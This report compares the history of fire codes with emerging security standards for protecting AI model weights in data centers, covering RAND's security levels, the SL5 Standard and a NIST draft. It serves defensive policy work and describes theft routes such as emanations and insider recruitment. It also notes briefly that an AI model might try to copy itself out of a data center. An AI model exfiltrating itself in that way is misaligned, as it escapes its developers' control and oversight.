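# What the history of building fire codes can teach standards for securing AI data centers

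## Fire codes, model weights and the terms of the comparison

A fire code is a set of legal rules for preventing fires in buildings, slowing the ones that start and getting people out. The rules depend on a system of committees, testing laboratories, engineers, inspectors and insurers that took more than a century to develop. AI data centers, the buildings full of specialised chips where companies train and run large AI models, have no comparably settled system for dealing with one of their worst hazards, the theft of a copy of a model. No security standard specific to these buildings existed when Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich wrote *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers the highest grade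 of protection. People drafting such standards could borrow a good deal from fire safety, provided the parts they borrow also work against thieves.

### One building, from drawing to occupation

Years before anyone designs a six-story hotel in an American city, committees have written most of the rules it must meet. Two private nonprofits dominate this work in the United States. The International Code Council publishes 15 model codes and revises them every three years, and the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), founded in 1896, publishes more than 300 codes and standards. A model code has no legal force of its own. The Congressional Research Service's *Building Codes, Standards, and Regulations* (2025) describes how the Code Council changes one. Anyone can propose an amendment. A committee with members from government, users (owners, designers, insurers) and producers (builders,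 manufacturers) hears the arguments and votes by simple majority. After public comment, public officials who write or enforce safety rules cast the final vote, along with some honorary members. A sprinkler manufacturer can therefore sit on the committee and argue for sprinklers, but cannot take part in the final vote.

A model code becomes law when a government adopts it. The United States has no national building code for ordinary buildings, so each state, city, tribe or territory may adopt all or part of a model code or write its own. New York City, for instance, amends NFPA's sprinkler standards in an appendix to its building code. Adoption can lag far behind publication. According to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, only about 35% of jurisdictions exposed to wind, flood or earthquake hazards had adopted hazard-resistant codes by early fiscal 2025.

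American law also divides fire rules between two codes. The building code governs how a hotel is built, while the fire code in the narrow sense governs how people use it afterwards, including how many guests the ballroom may hold, who maintains the sprinklers and where the kitchen may store fuel. The two overlap heavily. According to the Congressional Research Service, fire experts estimate that about 75% of a typical building code deals with fire safety. For simplicity, this report uses "fire code" for the fire rules in both.

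The hotel's architect cannot tell by looking at a door how long it will hold back a fire, so a laboratory exposes a sample to a standard furnace test. The time that a wall, floor or door withstands the test is its fire-resistance rating. If the product passes, the laboratory publishes a statement saying so, called a listing, and backs it with checks at the factory. Codes cite the tests by name. For example, NFPA (2020), an update to the organization's fire code, lists UL 10C, a fire test for door assemblies, among the publications on which the code relies.

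Architects and engineers combine the listed products into a design. On a larger project, the team may include a fire protection engineer, who designs the sprinklers, alarms and exit routes. The drawings go to the authority having jurisdiction, the official or office with legal power to approve a building and enforce the code. Plan reviewers check the drawings and issue a permit. Inspectors visit during construction, often several times, because a finished ceiling hides the work above it. Fire officials test the alarms and sprinklers before guests move in, and fire inspectors may continue to visit for as long as the hotel stands.

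Insurers price whatever risk remains. They use model codes to estimate that risk, and they have an interest in whether anyone enforces the codes. American property insurers support a research body, the Insurance Institute for Business and Home Safety, which writes its own voluntary building standards and rates 18 hurricane-prone coastal states on how well they adopt and enforce building codes.

### Prescriptive rules and performance-based standards

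A prescriptive rule specifies what the designer must build or install. A performance-based standard specifies what the building must achieve, and the designer chooses how to achieve it and must show that the method works. The hotel's exit stairs can serve as an example of both.

A prescriptive code specifies the fire rating of the walls around an exit stair. The Washington Administrative Code's *Interior exit stairways and ramps*, in a version in force until March 2024, required the enclosure to have a fire-resistance rating of at least two hours where the stair connected four or more stories, and at least one hour where it connected fewer. The count included basements but not mezzanines. An inspector can check compliance from the drawings and the laboratory's listing, without judging how a fire in a particular hotel would develop.

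The performance-based version requires that occupants be able to leave before smoke reaches them. New Zealand wrote a requirement of this kind into law in 1992. *Performance-Based Codes* (Meacham, 2021) reproduces the clause, which calls for escape routes that give occupants "adequate time" to reach a safe place before the fire overcomes them. The clause doesn't mention walls or hours, so a designer might meet it with a two-hour wall, fans that keep smoke out of the stair, or more stairs.

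Someone then has to turn "before smoke reaches them" into a number. For the atrium lobby in Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Up to Snuff*, engineers used the moment when the smoke layer would sink to within 10 feet of the occupied floors, a criterion from the building code of Anaheim, California. The designer compares the time until that moment with the time people need to get out. The local authority still decides whether to accept the argument. Building Design+Construction's *How performance-based egress solutions help maintain the integrity of building designs* adds that a few prescriptive requirements still apply to designers who take this route.

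Most performance-based codes keep the old rules in some form. Meacham traces their common structure to a Nordic scheme of 1976 with five tiers, which are easier to follow on the hotel stair:

- The goal is what society wants, here that people survive hotel fires.
- The functional requirement puts the goal in terms of the building: guests have time to reach a safe place.
- The operative requirement makes it specific, for example by fixing how low the smoke may come while guests are still leaving.
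- Verification is the test or calculation that shows the building complies.
- An acceptable solution is a ready-made design that the authorities already take as sufficient, such as the two-hour wall.

New Zealand's building ministry, MBIE, treats following an acceptable solution as one way of complying with the code. For most buildings it is also the cheaper way, because no one has to prove from scratch that the design complies.

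The same rule can be prescriptive for one party and performance-based for another. The two-hour requirement tells the hotel what wall rating it needs, but leaves the company that makes the wall free to choose the material. A building can also meet either kind of rule without anyone knowing how safe it is. Meacham asks what counts as "adequate" time to escape under a performance rule, and what makes a 29-foot dead-end corridor different from a 31-foot one under a prescriptive rule. Both kinds of rule depend on a judgment about tolerable risk that their writers have rarely quantified.

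### What model weights are and where they sit

A trained AI model's weights are the numbers that training has adjusted until the model does its job well. Someone who copies them can run the model, given computing power and the model's architecture, which is the structure the numbers fit into. A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). The report explains that weights are such an attractive target because they contain the end result of all the computing power, data and research that went into the model. It quotes training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both leading models at the time, and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

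In a data center, the weights sit on storage servers as large files, and operators load them into the memory of AI chips when the model runs. Thiergart and colleagues list the systems that need direct access to the weights: those for training, inference (running the model to get answers), fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and research into how the model works inside. Encryption can protect the files in storage and on the network, but the data are unencrypted in the chip's memory during computation. Developers also cannot isolate the weights of a commercial model completely, because customers have to reach the model over the internet. RAND counted five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, public access through an online interface, and installations where a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises.

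Weights do suit a comparison with buildings in one respect, their size. Frontier models run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise one or pass it on in conversation. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) contrast weights with the techniques used to build models, which spread through code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories. A developer can gather the weights, unlike the techniques, onto a small number of guarded servers.

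Weight theft means copying a model's weights to machines that the developer does not run; "exfiltration" is the transfer itself. The developer keeps the original but cannot monitor or delete the stolen copy, and the thief can make more copies at almost no cost. Improving security afterwards protects only the developer's own copy. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports on a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

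### RAND's five security levels

The same RAND report introduced the SL1 to SL5 scale that most discussion of weight theft now uses. Each security level is defined by the attacker that a system at that level should stop. The figures below describe one operation against one target, in the 2024 report's wording as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
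|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person with their own tools, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with far fewer resources but real access |
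| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as intelligence agencies | 100 people with mixed skills, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources behind them |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 SL4-sized operations a year, whereas the SL5 row covers only the handful they prioritize most. RAND also words its claim for SL5 more weakly. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attacker, but an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" its attacker.

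To match defences to attackers, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to armed break-in, and asked the experts to rate how feasible each was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND then assigned defences against each method to the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 for it, and adjusted the result after further rounds of consultation. The resulting benchmark for each level is a list of controls, or specified security measures. At SL3, for example, more than one person must authorise sensitive operations on the weights. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. At SL5, the stored weights, except for copies in production use, are kept on a network with no outside connection. The number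 of independent layers of defence is two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

In fire-code terms, RAND's definitions are performance-based (stop this attacker) and its benchmarks are prescriptive (install these controls). RAND placed the benchmarks nearer the prescriptive end and acknowledged that both approaches carry risks. An organisation can follow a flexible framework and still be insecure, while a rigid one can distract it from its actual needs. RAND offered the benchmarks to inform security teams and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

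It is uncertain how well the listed measures would meet each level's definition, especially at the higher levels. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. They disagreed on fundamentals at SL4 and SL5, where some thought the SL3 list would already stop everyone and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024. Neither that judgement nor RAND's feasibility scores, which also date from 2024, show how well any company protects its weights today. Sella Nevo, the lead author, warns in a later essay (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*) that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If so, an attacker with $10,000 and a few weeks may be able to do more than when RAND drew up the scale.

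### Where fire and theft differ

A separate RAND study has already looked to other fields for help with AI security. It examined how nuclear, chemical and health care regulators get organizations to follow security standards, and identified four things such a regime needs: capable institutions, security requirements, ways to verify compliance, and enforcement. Fire safety has versions of all four, but it has mostly not had to defend against an opponent.

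Given the fuel, the air and the shape of the room, fire spreads in much the same way every time, whereas a thief studies the defences and chooses where to strike. Suppose a two-hour fire wall has one unsealed hole where a pipe passes through. In a fire, the hole matters only if the flames reach that stretch of wall, but a thief who has seen the drawings will start there. (An arsonist also chooses where to start, but the fire then spreads like any other.) RAND tells defenders at SL3 to allow for attackers who have "spent more time researching the system than its developers". It also points out that strength in one place does not make up for weakness in another, since a thief can bypass all the protection around the main copy of the weights by stealing a forgotten, less secure one. Attackers also keep inventing methods, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, so no list of attack routes stays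 complete. Published rules, standard tests, inspections and records of past losses were all developed for a hazard that does not adapt to them, so each part of the fire system has to be tested separately against attackers who can.

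## How disasters turned into prescriptive fire rules

Many fire code rules go back to a particular fire. *A History of U.S. Building Codes* (Mathewson) repeats the trade's saying that codes are "written in blood". *Implementation of a Performance-Based Building Code in the United States* (Birmingham, Connery and Kahan, 2001) quotes a blunter phrase, "burn and learn", from an interview with a government official.

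The full process from fire to rule has seven stages. A fire causes a loss that people find intolerable, and someone investigates it. A committee drafts a rule, the public comments on the draft, and the committee's parent body votes on it. Governments then adopt the rule into law, and the committee revises it about every three years. This process developed slowly. In the 1660s Parliament wrote London's rules itself, and standing committees appeared in America only in the 1890s.

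### London, 1666

The Great Fire of London destroyed 13,200 houses and 87 churches, according to UK Parliament's *An Act for rebuilding the City of London*. Parliament responded in February 1667 with the *Rebuilding of London Act 1666* (the English legal year then began in March). The preamble states the aim that "great and outragious Fires" be "reasonably prevented", but the Act required builders to follow set dimensions rather than show that a house achieved this aim.

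The Act allowed only four sorts of houses. The smallest, on by-lanes, had two stories plus a cellar and a garret. Their front and rear walls had to be two bricks thick up to the top of the first story and one and a half bricks thick above that. The party walls between neighbors had to be one and a half bricks thick up to the garret. Houses on larger streets needed thicker walls. All outside walls had to be brick or stone, although builders could use oak around ground-floor shop fronts.

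The City could appoint sworn surveyors to check the work. A house that broke the rules counted as a public nuisance, and its builder went to jail unless he pledged to demolish or correct it. Under the Act, whoever built first put up the party wall, and the neighbor could not build against it until he had repaid half the cost with 6 percent interest. If brickmakers colluded or overcharged, judges could set their prices.

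Colonial cities such as Boston passed their own building acts, with less success. Mathewson notes that most people could not afford brick, stone or tile, and that many places had no inspectors. People kept building in wood, and house fires continued.

### Sprinklers around Boston, 1895–96

The next case began with inconsistent sprinkler standards rather than a disaster. Sprinklers had spread from New England's textile mills, and according to NFPA, installers within 100 miles of Boston were following nine different standards by the mid-1890s. Casey Grant, interviewed for Fire & Safety Journal Americas' *Growth, challenges, and milestones*, calls the result a "plumber's nightmare". An insurer covering mills in several towns could not assume that their sprinkler systems met the same standard.

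A group met in Boston in 1895 to agree on one set of rules. The meeting led to the founding of NFPA the following year and to its first standard, for installing sprinklers, which is now NFPA 13. Electrical work also had competing standards, five by the end of 1895, and the first National Electrical Code followed in 1897. NFPA's second president, Uberto Crosby, regularly brought different groups together to agree on general principles, and the organization says its technical committees still work that way.

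### Baltimore, 1904

On February 7, 1904, a fire started in a basement in Baltimore's business district, probably from a cigar or cigarette. Engine companies from Washington arrived by train within hours and found that their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. Other companies came from as far away as New York and Altoona, but only some could connect. The fire burned for thirty hours and destroyed 1,526 buildings over seventy city blocks. *Major U.S. Cities Using National Standard Fire Hydrants* (Seck and Evans, 2004), a survey for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives these details and describes the mismatched hose threads as a commonly cited factor in the destruction. Nobody can say how many blocks a standard thread would have saved.

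Hydrant makers had patented their own connections, partly to keep competitors out. In 1904 an employee of the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) counted about 600 sizes and variations of hose coupling across the country. Both NFPA and the insurers had asked for a national standard for hose threads before 1904 but got little support. An early NIST circular cites the Boston fire of 1872 and the Baltimore fire as proof that couplings needed to be uniform.

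In 1905, after the Baltimore fire, an NFPA committee settled on a standard 2.5-inch hose outlet with 7.5 threads per inch and a 4.5-inch outlet for fire engines with 4 threads per inch. Associations of fire chiefs, waterworks and insurers endorsed the standard, and the dimensions have not changed since.

The cities were much slower. By 1914 only 287 of about 8,000 American cities and towns had couplings and hydrants that met the standard. Although 897 cities had agreed to adopt it by 1917, only 390 were using it. The number using it reached 700 in 1924, and some of those cities had changed over only after a major fire of their own.

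Oakland, California, switched to standard hydrant connections only after a wildfire struck the city in October 1991. Engines arriving with standard 2.5-inch couplings could not connect to the city's 3-inch hydrant outlets. The fire killed 25 people and destroyed almost 2,450 houses and 437 apartments. High winds and dry conditions contributed greatly to these losses, and Seck and Evans list the couplings as one problem among many.

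A century after the Baltimore fire, Seck and Evans checked how many large cities complied with the hydrant standard. No central record existed, so they relied mostly on a hydrant manufacturer's files and wrote to every fire chief for confirmation. Of the 48 most populous cities, 18, including Baltimore, had hydrants that fully met the standard. About 40 had the standard hose outlet, but most of those had a different size or thread on the larger outlet for engines. Five cities, including Chicago and San Francisco, had neither standard outlet. The low number of compliant cities somewhat overstates the danger, because fire engines now commonly carry adaptors for neighboring cities' hydrants.

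The standard was sound and free to read, but a city that switched had to pay for new fittings immediately. Its hoses already fitted its own hydrants, so the city would benefit only in a fire large enough to need outside help, which most city councils will never see.

### The insurers' model code, 1905

The insurers also wanted better buildings. Seventy-five companies formed the National Board of Fire Underwriters in 1866, and by 1875 its members collected over 90 percent of American insurance premiums, according to Crawford and Goh (2025), in *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management*. The Board published a model building law in 1891 and a complete model building code in 1905, which Mathewson counts as the first model code. Any jurisdiction that wanted the code received free copies and help with training. Many cities adopted it, whole or with changes, while others kept their own codes.

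The Board did more to promote its code than NFPA could do for the hydrant thread. The Baltimore fire had cost over $50 million, of which insurers owed $30 million, and afterwards the Board appointed a Committee of Twenty to examine fire danger in crowded city centers. The committee inspected 55 large cities, which cost the insurers $183,635, and told each what to fix, starting with adopting the model code. Within eighteen months of the first report, 43 of these cities had spent a combined $5 million on their fire defenses. St. Louis had carried out 55 percent of the committee's recommendations within a year. Crawford and Goh do not say how much the cities would have spent anyway so soon after the Baltimore fire. Still, a city council has a harder time doing nothing when the companies that insure its taxpayers send it a list of the city's defects.

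### The Triangle factory, 1911

On March 25, 1911, a fire killed 146 workers at the Triangle Shirtwaist Company, which occupied the top three floors of the ten-story Asch Building in Manhattan. Many of them were between 14 and 23 years old. *The Basis for Egress Provisions in U.S. Building Codes* (Bukowski and Kuligowski) notes that New York had required escape stairs in some buildings since 1860. Locked exits still contributed to the deaths, because workers could not reach the stairs behind them.

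Two inquiries followed the Triangle Shirtwaist fire of March 1911. NFPA's Committee on Fireproof Construction presented a report on the fire at the association's annual meeting in late May, which *Fire Protection History-Part 153* (Schulte, 2013) reproduces. New York's Factory Investigating Commission conducted the other inquiry. In 1913 its counsel described the outcome as a new Industrial Board that would write detailed safety rules for different industries. US Deadly Events' *1911 — March 25, Fire, Triangle Shirtwaist Company, Asch Bldg., New York, NY* quotes the passage.

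NFPA had no committee focused on getting people out of buildings until June 28, 1913, when its executive committee created the Committee on Safety to Life. In its resolution, which appears in Building Code Resource Library's *Fire Protection History Part 90* (2012), the executive committee told the new committee to reconsider NFPA's existing standards and to consider new ones, "with particular reference to exit facilities". The Building Exits Code came out in 1927, sixteen years after the Triangle Shirtwaist fire, and later became the Life Safety Code. Frances Perkins, who witnessed the fire and later became Secretary of Labor, was one of NFPA's first female members.

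### How a draft becomes law today

Nobody at NFPA now has to wait for a disaster to propose a change, because each code comes up for revision on a published schedule. A 2013 notice on govinfo, the federal government's publishing site, gives the interval as three to five years and the length of one revision as about two years. The timetable in NFPA (2024), a set of minutes from its fire code committees, shows what happens in that time:

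- The public could send in proposed changes until April 4, 2024.
- The technical committee met in late June 2024 to write a first draft. Each revision needs a two-thirds vote in a committee ballot, according to the trade publication PHCPPros.
- NFPA scheduled the draft's release for February 13, 2025, and gave the public ten weeks to comment.
- The committees had until December 18, 2025, to finish a second draft in response to the comments.

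That left two steps for 2026, a vote by NFPA's members and final approval by its Standards Council. If a first draft attracts no comments, it can go straight to the Council without a second draft or a vote. A member who wants to overturn a committee's decision must give notice of a motion beforehand. According to Electrical Contractor, another trade publication, the motion can only accept or reject material already in the record.

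Each state or city then decides whether to adopt the new edition. While the 2017 edition of the electrical code was in preparation, NFPA's policy institute found that nearly a third of states had skipped at least one update in the previous ten years, and that many had amended the code to remove safety requirements.

### Why the early rules were prescriptive

When Parliament specified walls two bricks thick, nobody could calculate how long such a wall would hold back a fire. American insurers did not pay for their first testing laboratory, the future Underwriters Laboratories, until 1894. People knew from experience that brick houses burned less readily than timber ones, and a rule based on experience has to describe what has worked.

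Such a rule is also easy to check. A surveyor in 1667 could count bricks. If the Act had instead required a house that would not pass fire to its neighbor, he would have had to judge a prediction, and a court would have had nothing to measure if the builder disagreed. The Act also defined the four sorts of houses so that builders "may the better know how to provide and fitt their materialls". Following the same reasoning, one group of American building officials published pamphlets after the Second World War with tables of timber sizes and nail spacing for houses, to save small builders the cost of an engineer.

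NFPA's early members knew they were giving up some accuracy for this simplicity. In a debate reproduced in Building Code Resource Library's *Fire Protection History Part 131*, a Mr. Stone objected to a single table of sprinkler pipe sizes because it required pipes wide enough for a water pressure of 20 pounds, even in a building with 100 pounds available. A Mr. Robinson replied that if they adjusted the table for pressure they would need "as many scales as there are cities". Stone thought a few bands of pressure would be enough. The single table made some owners pay for wider pipe than they needed, but any installer could use it without knowing much hydraulics.

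Members could also cite past fires to argue against a rule they thought too strict. Building Code Resource Library's *Fire Protection History Part 92* reports that another member, a Mr. Forster, used NFPA's fire records to argue that ten sprinkler heads had put out or contained 81 percent of fires. He concluded that water supply requirements were often excessive. But a strict water supply rule is presumably meant for the other 19 percent of fires, and his figure provides little information about those.

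### What goes wrong

Rules written after a disaster tend to fit that disaster. London's rules on walls were meant to keep fire from crossing the city and did not help a worker trapped behind a locked door. Even the lesson about exits was not applied reliably from one kind of building to the next. In 1942, fifteen years after the Building Exits Code appeared, 492 people died in the Cocoanut Grove nightclub in Boston, where the crowd had blocked doors that opened inwards. Two years later, animal cages blocked exits during a circus fire in Hartford, Connecticut. NFPA describes a 1958 fire at a Chicago school, which killed 92 children and three nuns, as the turning point for school safety. Some of these deaths may reflect poor enforcement more than a gap in the rules, but the general principle had been in print for years before each fire.

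New rules also tend to exempt existing buildings. The London Act covered only houses "hereafter erected", so a timber house that had survived the fire could stay as it was. Modern codes usually do much the same through grandfathering, which lets a building that was legal when built remain legal until its owner makes major alterations or changes its use. The owner followed the law at the time, and widening a stair in an occupied hotel costs far more than designing a wider one from the start. But most people live and work in existing buildings, so a new rule protects few of them at first. Authorities sometimes apply newer rules to existing buildings too. In 2016 the federal agency that runs Medicare announced that health care facilities had to meet the 2012 edition of the Life Safety Code.

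A rule that requires a particular material excludes competing materials, including those invented later. By the 1920s many American cities had what Mathewson calls "specification codes", which told builders exactly what to do and offered few alternatives. The federal government received so many complaints about the cost that in 1921 the Department of Commerce set up a committee to study the codes and recommend better ones. Later codes increasingly required a fire-resistance rating instead of a particular material, an early step towards the performance-based codes of recent decades.

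Manufacturers have an interest in which products the rules name, and they sit on the committees. Minutes from 2024 list 24 members of the committee that coordinates NFPA's fire code. Six came from manufacturers, six were special experts, five were enforcers and three were users. Insurers, installers, labor and testing laboratories had one each, and the consumer category was empty.

### Allied Tube v. Indian Head

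The best-known abuse of the process concerned conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors. Nearly all of it was steel until 1980, when a subsidiary of Indian Head began to sell conduit made of PVC. The plastic was flexible, cheaper to install and less prone to short circuits, but there was some scientific evidence that it might burn and give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. Indian Head asked NFPA to add PVC conduit to the National Electrical Code. The expert panel first refused and then agreed, subject to a vote at the annual meeting.

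Any of NFPA's 31,500 members could vote there if they had belonged for at least 30 days. Allied Tube & Conduit, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, worked with others in the steel trade to sign up 230 new members to vote against plastic conduit. Allied alone recruited 155, including the wife of a sales director. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, the companies spent over $100,000 on fees and attendance. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and when to vote. Plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390, but would have won by 390 to 164 without the recruits. Indian Head appealed to NFPA's board, which decided that the steel makers had circumvented the rules without breaking them.

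Indian Head sued under antitrust law, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which the law then tripled. Allied argued in its defense that antitrust law allows companies to lobby a government together, even to harm a competitor. It said that influencing the Electrical Code amounted to lobbying the states, since so many of them enacted the code almost automatically.

The Supreme Court rejected this in 1988 by seven votes to two. It held that NFPA was not a legislature, because no government had given it official authority and some of its decision-makers stood to gain from restricting trade. An economically interested party that helps set a private association's product standard therefore has no immunity for the effect that the standard has "of its own force in the marketplace". That effect was considerable because testing laboratories normally refused to list products that fell outside the code,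 many insurers would not cover buildings that departed from it, and many inspectors and contractors would not use such products, regardless of local law. The Court added that obeying an association's rules is not a sufficient defense if the rules fail to prevent economically interested members from biasing the standard. It did not decide what else would count as a violation.

The International Code Council reserves the final vote for public officials. That rule would have shut out the steel companies' recruits, but interest groups can still recruit officials to vote. Each government that belongs to the Council has between 4 and 12 votes and often leaves some unused. Mathewson describes how a group that favored energy efficiency helped sympathetic governments fill their unused voting places before the vote on the 2021 energy code. Proposals for more insulation that had failed at two hearings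 then passed in the online vote. For its next energy code, the Council switched to a process in which committees give final approval.

### What the committees gain

Justice White, who dissented in *Allied Tube* with Justice O'Connor, thought the ruling would do more damage than the vote-packing had. Legislatures rely on standards organizations, White wrote, because the people who design, make and sell a product understand it best. He warned that some of those people would keep quiet about real dangers if they risked triple damages whenever a competitor's product failed to get approval. The majority answered that companies could still safely present accurate evidence to a nonpartisan body. White doubted that a company could count on a jury to recognize when it had done only that.

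White was surely right that governments depend heavily on the committees. The Electrical Code ran to more than 700 pages and came out every three years, and 25 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it word for word. Few legislatures could write such a code, let alone keep it up to date. If each had tried, the country might have had something like the nine sprinkler standards around Boston. An open process also puts objections on the record, where someone who knows the subject can answer them, and the regular revisions guarantee that people can resubmit rejected proposals.

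Allied's lawyer told the justices at oral argument that NFPA admitted plastic conduit to the code at the next revision, in 1984, but only for buildings of up to three stories, because of continuing doubts about its safety in a fire (transcript, Supreme Court of the United States, *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc*, 1988). The steel makers therefore had a respectable argument in 1980, at least for tall buildings, but none of their recruits made it at the meeting.

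## The security rules AI data centers have now

As of December 2026, someone planning a secure AI data center can consult four kinds of documents. General security standards cover computer systems of every kind, a private task force has drafted a standard for the highest security level, NIST has published a draft analysis of AI data centers, and three American states have passed laws that mention model weights. None of these works like an adopted fire code, which specifies what the builder must install and lets an official reject the building. The general standards are the most settled of the four, but their writers had other kinds of computer systems in mind.

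### General standards and the training cluster

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) surveys the most widely used security standards and examines where they fail in a data center that trains frontier models. It covers several NIST documents, including SP 800-53 (a large catalogue of controls) and the Cybersecurity Framework (a general guide to managing risk). It also covers ISO/IEC 27001 (the international standard for running a security program), SOC 2 (which auditors use to report on service companies), and the Cloud Security Alliance's control lists. To keep the problem manageable, the think tank considered only a data center that one company owns and uses for its own training.

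Its main finding is that these standards work well in the environments they were written for, but that training clusters differ from those environments, partly in where data flows. Ordinary security concentrates on traffic entering and leaving the building, and on checkpoints between parts of the network. During training, thousands of chips exchange intermediate results at very high speed over a network with no points where a security device could inspect the traffic. Monitoring tools that work in an office network may be unable to keep up. Even when staff spot something suspicious, stopping a training run to investigate wastes expensive computing time.

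The management network is another weak point. Administrators use it to reach the baseboard management controller, a small separate processor in each server that lets them restart the machine or replace its low-level software remotely. An intruder who takes over this network can spread across the cluster. The think tank recommends giving the network the strictest protection on the site.

Developers save copies of a partly trained model, called checkpoints, so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails. These copies are portable, and existing standards do not adequately cover the systems that store them. Commercial data center standards also usually require little protection against emanations, the electromagnetic and other signals that working hardware gives off. IAPS warns that an attacker who measures these signals may be able to infer secrets such as encryption keys, and that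 current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this.

The Foundation for American Innovation advises operators to start from NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems and write an overlay, a document that adds to or changes a catalogue of controls for a particular use. It also wants the industry to agree on terms for events such as weight theft and checkpoint tampering, which current standards don't name.

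### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force, a project of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, published an overlay of this kind in March 2026. They assume the attacker RAND set for SL5, who has about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. They mainly have in mind a developer that is close to automating AI research completely and so earns more by using its best model for research inside the company than by serving customers with it. This explains the standard's most drastic rule, which forbids any connection between the protected network and the outside world. A company that sold online access to the same model could not follow the rule.

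The standard covers model weights, research that would help a rival build a similar model, and the data going into a protected model and the answers coming out. Version 0.1 acknowledges that an AI model might try to copy itself out of the building, but has no measures specifically for that.

An overlay fills in blanks that SP 800-53 leaves to each organization. One control requires "access control vestibules", pairs of interlocking doors that stop one person from following another inside, at locations the organization chooses. The SL5 Standard specifies every entrance and exit of the protected zone. Version 0.1 does this for about 40 controls, all chosen because they take years to prepare. Most of the remaining controls are meant to come from a Defense Department baseline called Impact Level 6.

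Three of the requirements show how the authors get from a threat to a control.

A foreign intelligence service may find it easier to bribe or threaten an employee than to break into a network. Companies can vet their staff, but Thiergart and colleagues consider private vetting inherently limited and think developers may need the government's help. Their standard therefore applies NIST's dual authorization control, which requires two people to approve an operation, mainly to operations involving protected models or the keys that encrypt them. At least one of the two must hold the highest of five staff clearances, which the company rechecks every 13 months. Software should enforce the rule, for example by splitting a secret between the two so that neither can act alone. An attacker then has to recruit two people. However, each organization decides which commands need two approvals, so two developers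 could both comply with different lists.

An AI chip holds a model's weights unencrypted while it computes, so an attacker who controls the server's main processor can copy them if that processor can read the chip's memory. The standard requires a chip that can block the server from reading its memory, whatever software the server runs. A data center operator cannot add this feature later, so the buyer has to require it in the purchase contract, and the manufacturer has to include it before the finished design goes to the factory. When the chips arrive, the buyer tests a sample to check that the isolation works and that the chips reject unauthorized code. A March 2026 assessment found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips did not meet this requirement because their memory isolation depended on the main processor.

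The standard requires radio shielding around the protected zone, filtered power and a ban on wireless devices to keep a receiver near the building from picking up signals that leak from the equipment. Racks that process protected models need a second layer of shielding, which must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. The second layer helps if the outer shield fails or someone gets a receiver inside. The 100-decibel figure comes from a National Security Agency (NSA) specification, and the standard lists as an open question whether a weaker shield would be enough.

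The standard's goal is performance-based, like RAND's definition of SL5, but its requirements are mostly prescriptive. Besides the 100 decibels, it requires two encryption devices from different manufacturers on every link between sites, and guards who respond to an alarm within five minutes where protected material is in open storage. It lets the operator decide some matters, including how to detect tampering and where to cap the amount of data that can leave the place where the weights are. It lacks the middle part of the Nordic scheme that Meacham describes, which is a test or calculation connecting the measures to the goal. An assessor using version 0.1 could establish that a rack reaches 100 decibels, but not that the site as a whole could stop 1,000 experts.

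The protected zone must also comply with the local fire code, which can conflict with the security rules. The SL5 Standard bans windows except where safety codes require them, and those must be shielded and impossible to open. Sprinkler pipes may enter only if the wall stays intact around them. The interlocking doors at every exit may be the hardest part to reconcile with the fire code. Locked doors trapped workers in the Triangle factory fire, so a fire official will want to know what the interlocking doors do during an alarm.

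### NIST's draft analysis

The federal government's work is at an earlier stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson 2026), a draft numbered NIST SP 800-239, compares AI data centers with the supercomputers that scientists use for simulations. NIST already has a security overlay for supercomputers and wants to know how much of it will apply to AI data centers. The draft responds to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers.

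The draft covers only the computing environment, meaning the systems that give users access, manage the machines, run the models and store the data. A related project will cover the site perimeter, the building, the equipment that controls power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff. Much of what the SL5 Standard requires, such as shielding and vetting, therefore falls outside the draft.

The draft finds that AI data centers are more exposed than supercomputers because they answer requests from many outside customers and constantly bring in data from elsewhere. Several companies may share the same chips, and traces of one customer's data can remain in memory when the next customer's job begins. The draft counts AI agents as potential insiders, along with employees and contractors. It also warns about distillation, in which an attacker trains a cheaper imitation on a model's answers.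 Physical barriers will not stop distillation, because it does not involve copying the weights.

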